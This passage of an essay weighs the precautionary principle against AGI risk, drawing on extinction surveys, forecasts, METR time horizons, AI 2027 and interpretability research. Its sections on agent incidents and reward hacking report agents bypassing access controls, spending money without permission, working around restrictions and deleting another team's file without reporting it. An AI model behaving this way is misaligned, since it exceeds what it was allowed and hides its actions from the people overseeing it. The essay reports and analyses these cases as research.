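Without a threshold, the principle turns into Manson's catastrophe principle and forbids nearly everything. The US Food and Drug Administration faced a small version of this problem in the 1980s, because a great many substances can in principle cause cancer. The agency argued that regulators should ignore those that are extremely unlikely to do so in the amounts people use. Regulators call such risks *de minimis*, from a Latin maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Carter and Peterson (2014), in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, mention food additives that give a person a 1 in 19 billion chance of cancer over a lifetime, which is too small a risk to justify precautions.

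Hopster (2021) observes in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle* that philosophers who disagree about nearly everything else in the principle agree that a threat must meet some threshold of credibility. Gardiner requires threats to be "realistic", and Resnik requires them to be "plausible".

A threshold can apply to a threat's probability or to the strength of the evidence for it, and a threat can meet one threshold without meeting the other. For example, astronomers understand very well how a large asteroid could wipe out humanity, but the chance that one will do so this year is tiny. Resnik's threshold is about evidence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he allows that a threat can be plausible even if people think it will almost certainly never happen.

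### Thirty percent for certain, or eighty percent perhaps

Carter and Peterson think the usual three-part analysis of the principle is too simple, because people can be more or less sure of a probability. In their example, people know for certain that activity A has a 30 percent chance of wiping out a species of salmon, and believe on weak evidence that activity B has an 80 percent chance of doing so. It isn't obvious which activity a regulator has more reason to restrict. Carter and Peterson argue that deciding requires a principle for weighing a probability against the strength of the evidence for it.

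The comparison depends partly on how dangerous people would think B is if the weak evidence turned out to be worthless. Suppose the evidence has a 25 percent chance of being sound. If B is harmless when the evidence is worthless, its overall chance of wiping out the salmon is 25 percent of 80 percent, or 20 percent, and A is the greater danger. But if B would still have a 20 percent chance of wiping them out, its overall chance rises to 35 percent, and B is the greater danger.

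The two cases also call for different remedies. More study of A would teach the regulator little, so the regulator only has to decide whether to restrict it, but a few months of research on B might show whether the 80 percent figure is right. Measurements of how often a model breaks its instructions in a particular test are evidence like that for A, while estimates of the chance that AGI will kill everyone rest on evidence like that for B, or worse.

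### Whether worse harms need less evidence

In everyday life, people usually want more evidence when more is at stake. A sign on the door may be enough to tell you that a bank opens on Saturdays, but if your friend's life depended on it, you would check. With precaution, higher stakes mean that less evidence is needed to justify acting, which Price sums up as "Big bang, low bar".

Carter and Peterson think this leads to a dilemma. If the standard of evidence is the same for every harm, supporters of precaution can't explain why catastrophes deserve special treatment. If the standard falls as the harm gets worse, somebody has to decide how bad the harm is, and people with different interests will disagree. An environmental agency may regard the loss of a salmon species as a disaster, while a construction company that wants to build there may not. In 2012, builders in Texas had to stop work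 on a $15 million highway project for several weeks because someone found a rare spider at the site.

The obvious ways of settling such disagreements don't work well. If a harm counts as severe whenever anyone considers it severe, nearly every harm will qualify. Averaging opinions is no better, because developers have reason to play down any damage and environmental agencies have reason to stress it. The average will then be about the same whether the real damage is large or small.

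The dilemma matters less when the harm is human extinction, because AI companies and their critics agree that nothing could be worse. It matters more for lesser harms. People who want to guard against mass unemployment, for instance, would first have to agree on how much unemployment is severe enough to justify a lower standard of evidence. Legislatures make such judgements routinely, so the need for one is hardly a reason to abandon precaution, but the principle doesn't specify where to set the threshold.

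### Which possibilities are real

Lowering the standard of evidence for worse harms becomes a problem if there is no minimum. Some people believe that 5G phone masts will cause terrible damage to public health. If a large enough harm could make up for any lack of evidence, governments would have to take the masts down.

Hopster avoids this by applying the tests in a fixed order. People first ask whether the threat is a real possibility, however bad it would be. They accept weaker evidence for worse harms only if the threat passes this first test. The fear of 5G fails it because it has no credible scientific basis, so the size of the imagined harm doesn't matter. Solar geoengineering might pass, in which case even limited evidence that it could cause a catastrophe would justify delaying its use.

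To judge whether a possibility is real, Hopster suggests asking:

- whether scientists understand the mechanism that would produce the harm;
- whether independent lines of evidence point to it;
- how far experts agree, and how good their reasons are;
- whether the system is one that tends to surprise people;
- whether anything similar has happened before.

These questions come from climate science. The collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, which could eventually raise sea levels by about 3.3 metres, is a credible threat when judged by them, although nobody knows when the ice would pass the point of no return. Hopster doesn't draw an exact line and says the boundary may be vague, with clear cases on either side.

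Once a possibility counts as real, Hopster wants people to plan for the upper end of the realistic range. Under this rule, if scientists can say only that a catastrophe has a probability between 0.001 and 10 percent, people should act as if the probability were 10 percent. This is risky advice where evidence is scarce, because anyone can raise the upper end by offering a higher guess. The advice is reasonable only if there are good scientific grounds for treating the whole range as realistic, and people dispute whether such grounds exist for AI.

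Hopster also argues that the right precaution depends on the kind of uncertainty. More research may be appropriate when findings are only preliminary. But if the system itself is hard to predict, research is unlikely to help soon, so the money should go to other protection.

### When the estimate itself is doubtful

Suppose scientists put the chance that a substance will give someone cancer at one in a billion, but there is only a 1 percent chance that their estimate is right. Carter and Peterson ask how a regulator should combine the two figures. Multiplying them gives one in 100 billion, so, absurdly, the substance appears safer the less the regulator trusts the estimate. Using a separate threshold for each figure isn't much better. The regulator might dismiss the risk from one substance as negligible but not the risk from a far less dangerous one, merely because the evidence about the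 second was slightly weaker.

Hopster defends multiplication as long as people keep to a single outcome, the worst realistic one. If the only evidence for a disaster becomes less trustworthy, people should worry about it less. This reasoning works for alarming estimates but not for reassuring ones, like the estimate for the cancer-causing substance. Multiplying the two figures counts only the case in which the estimate is correct, and the regulator must add the case in which it is wrong. If the chance of cancer in that second case is 1 in 1,000, the overall chance is also about 1 in 1,000, a million times the scientists' figure.

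A regulator who doubts an estimate of a risk will usually revise it upward if it was reassuring and downward if it was alarming. But the regulator needs some idea of what the risk would be if the estimate were wrong, and for a new technology that may be little more than a guess.

A related argument comes from the debate about AI consciousness. Some philosophers want to protect any AI that has a significant chance of being sentient (able to have good or bad experiences). Jonathan Birch sets no numerical threshold and asks whether the chance would be "irresponsible to ignore". McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, replies that estimates of AI sentience are too uncertain for anyone to be confident that a system is above or below the threshold. The precautionary principle is meant to guide people when they are uncertain, but they are just as uncertain about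 whether it applies. Banning every AI whose consciousness is uncertain doesn't solve this, because people also disagree about which systems those are. Some are confident that today's language models aren't conscious, but others don't share that confidence.

If a government takes precautions against any catastrophe with a probability above 1 percent, and reasonable estimates range from far below 1 percent to far above it, the government doesn't know whether its rule applies. It can reduce this problem by taking cheap measures at a low threshold and expensive ones at a much higher threshold. An error near either threshold then does less damage than it would if the whole response depended on a single threshold.

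McClelland suggests that researchers could ask whether an AI has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious, which is easier than asking whether it is conscious. We can know that sharks don't experience colour without knowing whether they are conscious, because their eyes can't tell colours apart. If an AI has no such states, it isn't sentient, but if it has some, researchers still need to know whether it is conscious. Tests of dangerous abilities have the same limitation. Testers can rule out a feared disaster for now if the AI lacks an ability the disaster requires, but finding that ability doesn't tell them how likely the disaster is.

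### What surveys and forecasts have found

Most of the numbers people quote about AI and extinction come from surveys. In 2023, researchers surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked 1,321 of them for the probability that future AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 percent. The mean was higher, at 16.2 percent, because a minority gave very high answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a similar question, worded slightly differently, put to an audience at Harvard. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent, but people who choose to attend an event about AI and extinction are not a typical group.

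Some individual researchers give even higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, whose new organisation received Coefficient Giving's largest safety grant, has put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent, according to Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

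Other studies give people time to think and exchange reasons. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. The experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasoning and could change their answers. They thought 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments added no new safeguards. They thought five would stay above 10 percent even with practical safeguards.

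In these figures, "catastrophe" means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy, so a cyberattack that cost more than $100 billion and killed nobody would count. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85 percent. The combined chance should be lower because the risks overlap a good deal. An AI-designed weapon, for example, could fall under several headings. Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarise what experts believe and that 10 percent is not an objective threshold.

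The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses a much stricter definition. Between May and June 2026, the institute asked a panel to estimate the chance that AI would kill more than 10 percent of the people alive (about 800 million) within a five-year period. The median expert's answer depended on how fast AI advances before 2030. If AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert put the chance at 0.08 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2100. If it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work, the estimate rose to 1 percent by 2030 and 10 percent by 2100.

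| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, with no date | Median 5% |
| AI experts in a forecasting tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| 272 AI experts, late 2025 | A catastrophe from AI's dangerous capabilities within five years, including financial ones | Mean 21.5% |
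| AI experts, mid-2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress |

(Superforecasters are people with training and a good record in predicting things like elections and wars.)

The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70 percent, and members of the public gave 35 percent. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, so people can take precautions against it without a theory of superintelligence.

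### The case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on any of the extinction estimates. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, on their website AI as Normal Technology, considers three ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic.

Forecasters can estimate a probability by counting similar past events, as car insurers do. But nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened, and comparisons with the industrial revolution or the extinction of animals reveal little about whether anyone could control superintelligent AI. Forecasters can also calculate a probability from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how often large ones should occur. There is no comparable theory of how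 AI will develop or how governments will respond. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal argues that a trend drawn from the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but would describe present AI rather than the future technology people fear.

Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have only their own judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Few participants changed their minds, even after months of trying to persuade one another.

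A forecaster's record doesn't help much either. Suppose two forecasters know the exact probability of every event, but one of them never gives an answer below 1 percent. That forecaster might rate a one-in-a-million risk 10,000 times too high. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that reliably showing the other forecaster to be better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. They also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who already fear AI are more likely to join the groups that make them.

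This is a strong argument against treating 5 percent as a measurement, but concluding from it that the risk is small would be Alexander's safe uncertainty fallacy. A regulator who dismisses a risk as negligible is also relying on an estimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the two sides don't have the same burden of proof. Governments would use the numbers to justify limiting people's freedom, so those who want the limits must defend the numbers. This argument is reasonable when applied to a ban on AI development, but much weaker against research grants, which don't restrict anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that forecasts may be useful to private decision-makers.

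Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. One reader replied that such policies should also help if the risk is high. The same reader asked how they could be so sure that restricting AI development would increase the danger when they think everyone else's predictions are unreliable. They promised to defend that claim in a later essay, but it needs the same kind of support they ask of other people.

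Their best example is a made-up forecast of an 80 percent chance that aliens will land within ten years. No one would take it seriously without evidence, however confident the forecaster was. Surveys of AI experts are better evidence, because the experts know a lot about AI and some give reasons. But the reasons matter more than the numbers they give, and the most useful evidence for judging those reasons comes from what AI systems do.

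### What AI agents have done

In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models and promised to track such behaviour more closely (ABC News, *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior*, 2026). By mid-October, its public list had grown to 19 incidents (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). In some of them, agents bypassed access controls or used data or money without permission. Anthropic disclosed similar behaviour by its model Claude the same month in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

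These incidents show that AI agents sometimes exceed their instructions on real computer systems, and that developers may not notice for a long time. Most of OpenAI's incidents happened in May or June, and the company didn't discover or disclose them until months later. In two cases, the agent went ahead with an action after its written reasoning raised the question of whether the action was ethical or permitted. So developers can't assume that a model will avoid an action just because it can recognise that the action may be wrong.

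Flaws in training could plausibly explain some of this behaviour. Developers often use automated graders to score an agent's work during training. Bengio argues that if a grader misses an agent's cheating and rewards the result, training makes the agent more likely to cheat next time. People who worry about misaligned AI can test this explanation, and it also suggests a fix. OpenAI says that it has improved its grading, extended its monitoring and cut off models' access to the live internet during training and evaluation.

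The incidents are much weaker evidence that AGI would cause a catastrophe. Many occurred during testing or internal use, and the agents in the cases Forlini describes were mostly pursuing assigned tasks by means nobody wanted. Taking control of a society would require far greater abilities, and probably an aim that persisted despite people's attempts to correct it. People also can't calculate a rate from the 19 listed incidents without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out and how many incidents went unnoticed.

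*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models, as of summer 2025, would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe, and called it "very low, but not fully negligible". So the company did not treat the risk as de minimis even before the 2026 incidents, though its conclusion concerned models that are now old and provides little evidence about AGI.

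### Which thresholds AI passes

By Hopster's tests, a catastrophe from AGI is a real possibility with rather weak support. Researchers can explain how training might produce an agent that does things its developers don't want, and the incidents show that such behaviour occurs in practice. They can explain less confidently how this would lead to catastrophe. Many experts think the risk is too large to ignore, but their estimates of it differ by a factor of a hundred or more. AI has often surprised its developers. Humanity's survival so far is only weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be alive to consider the question if an earlier technology had killed everyone.

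| Standard | Does a catastrophe from AGI meet it? |
|---|---|
| Someone can imagine it | Yes, but so does almost anything |
| There are credible reasons to think it could happen | Yes, though the evidence is indirect |
| The chance of extinction is above Price's limit of 1 in 10 million | Very probably, if the forecasts have any value |
| The chance is at least 10 percent within five years | Only by broad definitions of catastrophe, and only by experts' guesses |
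| The probability is reliable enough for exact calculation | No |

The forecasts would have to be far too high for the risk from AI to fall below Price's limit. The superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent is 38,000 times the limit. Someone who gave this figure only a 1 percent chance of being right, and otherwise put the risk at zero, would still estimate the risk at about 1 in 26,000, which is 380 times the limit. The same calculation would make an alien landing look alarming if it started from an invented 80 percent, so it supports precaution about AI only because there are independent reasons to take that threat seriously.

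According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, many risk management frameworks treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", which would normally make safeguards compulsory. The 272 experts' answers exceed that threshold for 18 kinds of risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which defined catastrophe much more strictly, gave only a 1 percent chance by 2030 even if progress is rapid. A government that cites the 10 percent standard should therefore say which catastrophe it means and decide whether to assess one release or the whole series.

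How strong the evidence should be also depends on the remedy. The economist Alan Randall thinks people should accept weaker evidence of a threat when the precaution is likely to produce better evidence. Testing agents, monitoring them and requiring companies to report incidents all produce such evidence, and they address behaviour that has already occurred. The case for these measures is strong even for someone who thinks AGI is far away. A decades-long halt would require much better evidence of catastrophe than anyone now has, or a willingness to give up a great deal to avoid a danger of unknown size.

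## Whether research on today's models would help with AGI

Even if AGI turns out to be dangerous, studying today's language models will make it safer only if the results still apply to it. Bouchard doubts that they will, because nobody knows which of many routes leads to AGI. Some of her doubt concerns facts that people can check. Since she wrote, AI has advanced a lot, and safety researchers have started to recheck their own best-known findings. Some of the forecasts that make preparation look urgent can also now be compared with what happened.

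### Progress in mathematics and the route to AGI

In *Shouldn’t we spend money on AGI safety, just in case?*, Bouchard lists the reasons people give for expecting AGI to develop from language models soon. They include theoretical essays, surveys, the opinions of company heads, the money going into AI, and rising test scores. She calls this "really thin evidence".

Test scores have since risen sharply. When Epoch AI introduced Tier 4, the hardest part of its FrontierMath test, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Models had therefore passed the 80 percent mark that Mathers had put to Bouchard, on the hardest tier, about nine months before his date.

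In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had gone unproved since 1859, so there was no solution for Claude to memorise. People therefore can't discount the proof as they can a test score, on the grounds that developers train their models on similar problems. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

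This refutes the view that language models can only rearrange what people have already written. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because mathematics suits present training methods unusually well. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model when its answer passes a check. A computer can check a proof or a program automatically, but nobody can write such a check for whether a research question is worth asking.

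METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, has begun to measure this difference. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's newer tests. In one, models designed new ways to evaluate AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kapoor, who argued against relying on extinction estimates, said these results didn't surprise him. Alpöge also guided much of the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, so that proof isn't a clear case of a model choosing its own direction.

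How much the mathematics should change someone's mind about the route to AGI depends on what they believed before. Suppose a person thinks such results are three times as likely if present methods lead to AGI as they are if something else does. If they previously gave present methods a 10 percent chance, they should now give them 25 percent. If they started at 1 in 1,000, they should rise only to about 3 in 1,000. The evidence should therefore move people who were unsure much more than people who were nearly certain, like Bouchard. A proof that took 17 million lines of Lean also doesn't test the quick learning that she considers essential to general intelligence.

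AI's contribution to AI research makes it harder to say whether research on today's models would help with AGI. METR studied that contribution at Anthropic in October 2026. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check this well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it was open to several interpretations.

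Such findings suggest that AGI is near, which people usually treat as support for alignment research on current models, but they don't necessarily show that AGI will resemble those models. If AI systems do much of the research, they may find a better design than the present one. AGI could then arrive within a few years and still differ from today's models more than the systems that slower, human-led research would have produced by the same date.

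### METR's time horizons

Much of the sense of urgency comes from a graph that METR first published in 2025. To make it, METR paid skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and recorded how long each task took. It then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long skilled professionals take to do tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing.

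METR finds this length by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures. The formula in a technical note from METR (2026) is equivalent to:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes. These figures imply a β of about 0.81. On the same curve, GPT-5 would complete an eight-hour task about 26 percent of the time.

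In the original data, horizons doubled every six or seven months. METR extended that trend and predicted that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Progress has been faster since. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time has fallen to about 3.6 months. If a week is 40 hours and that pace continues, models will reach a one-month horizon around mid-2027.

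Forecasters who knew the graph well have also guessed too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one in five chance that it would exceed 40. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a new Claude model. Cotra wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026), though METR's estimate was very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

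Bouchard says that several reviews have debunked the graph. One of its main authors, writing for METR (2026), concedes a good deal to the critics:

- A horizon of five hours doesn't mean that people can hand over every five-hour task, since many jobs need far more than 50 percent reliability. To measure a 99 percent horizon, METR would need about 300 very varied tasks in each range of lengths, and the original study had only about 170 tasks in all.
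- Most of the longest tasks have no recorded human times, only estimates.
- The tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others.
- Horizons vary enormously between kinds of work. For using a computer by looking at its screen, they were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

The last point is also a problem for METR's larger ambition. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a critical essay, describes METR as hoping to measure roughly any model on any task with a single scale. A gap of 40 to 100 times is between five and seven doublings, so at the original rate of growth, skill at using a screen would be about three to four years behind skill at writing software. A single number therefore can't show how close AI is to doing everything.

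METR's time-horizon scale assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped that assumption, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A period in which time horizons doubled rapidly may partly reflect an easy part of the scale.

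Until March 2026, METR's curve-fitting mistakenly included a penalty. When METR changed its set of tasks earlier that year, it acknowledged that the new set probably measured a slightly different trend (METR, 2026).

None of this debunks the main finding. METR's author stands by the rate of growth and says that the horizon of any particular model matters much less. That is a good defence, because horizons have grown from seconds to days. If METR's figure for a model is twice too high, models reach that horizon only one doubling later, or about four to seven months. The graph is good evidence that AI is improving very fast at self-contained software work, but it isn't a forecast of AGI, and anyone who uses it as one needs further arguments.

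### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, extends METR's trend to estimate when AI would replace a leading company's programmers. The project's forecasters then used their own judgement to estimate how much such an AI would speed up research and what would follow. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives within a few years and may wipe out humanity. According to *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, millions of people have read, watched or heard the scenario, including the Vice President of the United States.

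Bouchard dismisses the underlying model as "made-up data and botched math". In the best-known technical criticism, published in 2025, titotal examined a version of the curve in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes four months, the one after takes 3.6, then 3.24, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take a total of 4 / (1 − 0.9), or 40 months. The model therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in 40 months whether AI can now do tasks of five seconds or five hours, so its forecast depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve rather than on the measurements.

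The authors corrected some errors and later replaced the model, but they defended a curve of this kind. They argued that an AGI could do tasks of any length that people can, so its horizon would be infinite, and growth must at some point become faster than exponential. METR's author considers this a good argument, but it doesn't show when the faster growth begins or how fast it is. In the newer model, changing a single parameter for this growth moves the date at which AI can replace programmers from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for choosing its value.

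The forecast's record so far is mixed. One LessWrong reader noted that its faster curve put the 80 percent horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, when GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes. By April 2026 the best model had reached only about an hour and a half. On the other hand, Mowshowitz calculates that the speed-up METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario. During 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast, moved their predicted dates for AGI later, then moved them earlier again in 2026.

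Bouchard is right that *AI 2027* is mostly judgement in numerical form, which makes it a poor basis for a precise date. That judgement still has some value, especially since one of its predictions, that AI would substantially accelerate AI research, seems to be happening. A donor can reasonably use *AI 2027* as one possible future to plan for, as robust planners do, but would be unwise to fund only projects that would help in that future.

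### When experts expect AGI

A larger group gives later dates. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked its panel for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists would agree that AGI exists. It also asked in which year they would expect this if it did happen. To count as AGI, a system had to be commercially available and meet two conditions:

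- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median year of 2050. The median superforecaster also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047. People often quote these years without the condition. Combining the experts' median answers gives a rough idea of the overall chances:

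| By the end of | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On these figures, AGI does not become more likely than not until the late 2050s. That is much later than forecasts of AGI within ten years, but a 20 percent chance by 2039 is also hard to reconcile with Bouchard's estimate of much less than 1 in 10,000 for the next decade.

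The definition is demanding, since an AI that could outperform nearly everyone in every office job except two wouldn't qualify. The survey closed before the FrontierMath and Riemann results. The panel's short-term forecasts were also soon out of date. It expected the longest 80 percent time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR reported a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes while the survey was still open.

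If AGI arrives later, alignment researchers will have more time to build on what they learn now, but AI developers will also have more time to change the technology. AGI will probably have a lot in common with the models of 2026 if it arrives in 2028, but this is much less certain if it arrives in 2057.

### What single neurons do

Before a safety finding can transfer to a future AGI, it has to hold up when re-examined and apply to other models that exist today. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, has just had an unusually public test of this kind.

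Some interpretability methods have produced false findings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several popular methods can yield plausible explanations of networks with random settings, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" related to social emotions, because they hadn't corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper recommends that researchers treat each explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against alternatives.

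The recent dispute is about neurons, the units in a network that respond more or less strongly to each input. For years, most researchers believed that a single neuron often mixes unrelated concepts. The most famous example is a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard theory, called superposition, is that a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own will represent unrelated concepts with the same neurons wherever they don't interfere. Researchers therefore trained second networks, such as sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts.

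In October 2026 Cammarata, who helped produce the original evidence, withdrew it. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes retraining that image network with ordinary design improvements but the same size and training data. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to 99–100 percent, and the result held for versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. A preliminary audit of the open language model Qwen3-32B found that roughly 90 percent of neurons had one main job, counting positive and negative responses separately. A 2023 project had put the share of interpretable neurons in an older model at about 1.7 percent. Cammarata warns that the 90 percent figure depends on what counts as one job and how many weak responses are included.

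A study from Anthropic's fellowship programme reached a compatible result by another method. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron contributes the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts that activate it look unrelated, but its effect is the same each time. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the sampled cases.

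In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. If so few neurons matter at any moment, people have a better chance of following what a model is doing. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested how far this result extends by allowing 23 open models the same increase in error and counting how many neurons each had to keep for every token (a word or part of a word).

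| Model family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, with the share falling from 37.9 to 21.5 percent in Gemma 3. But the number of neurons needed still rose, because the total grew much faster than the share fell. The finding therefore holds in larger models but is less useful there, since tracing a single prediction in the largest Gemma model means examining about twenty times as many neurons as in the smallest. The largest model in the study had 35 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest models have. testingthewaters (2026),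 in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on those companies' private designs.

Bouchard could fairly cite this episode, since a field spent years building tools around a finding that one of its discoverers now considers a misreading, all within a single type of AI. But the researchers found the problem by experimenting on real networks, which nobody could have done with an imaginary AGI. The correction also made the subject look easier than they had thought.

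In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to examine "unlearning", a safety method that trains a model to forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so a developer who relied on those methods would have a false sense of security about a model that exists today. Neurons also helped auditors find behaviour that researchers had deliberately hidden in models, but for spotting harmful text they usually did less well than ordinary classifiers trained on labelled examples.

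### How often agents cheat

Findings about behaviour do not always carry over reliably, even between models of the same age. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published rates of "reward hacking", in which an agent cheats to complete a task. It ran each model through 25 scenarios. In one, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026).

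| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, although all of these systems are large language models that act as agents. Being a language model therefore isn't enough to explain why an agent cheats. Developers can apparently do a lot to reduce cheating, which is encouraging for near-term alignment research. But someone who had studied only Gemini 3.8 Flash would have badly misjudged how often GPT-6.2 Astra cheats, and a study of either might mislead people about AGI.

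The exact figures are uncertain, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. It pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

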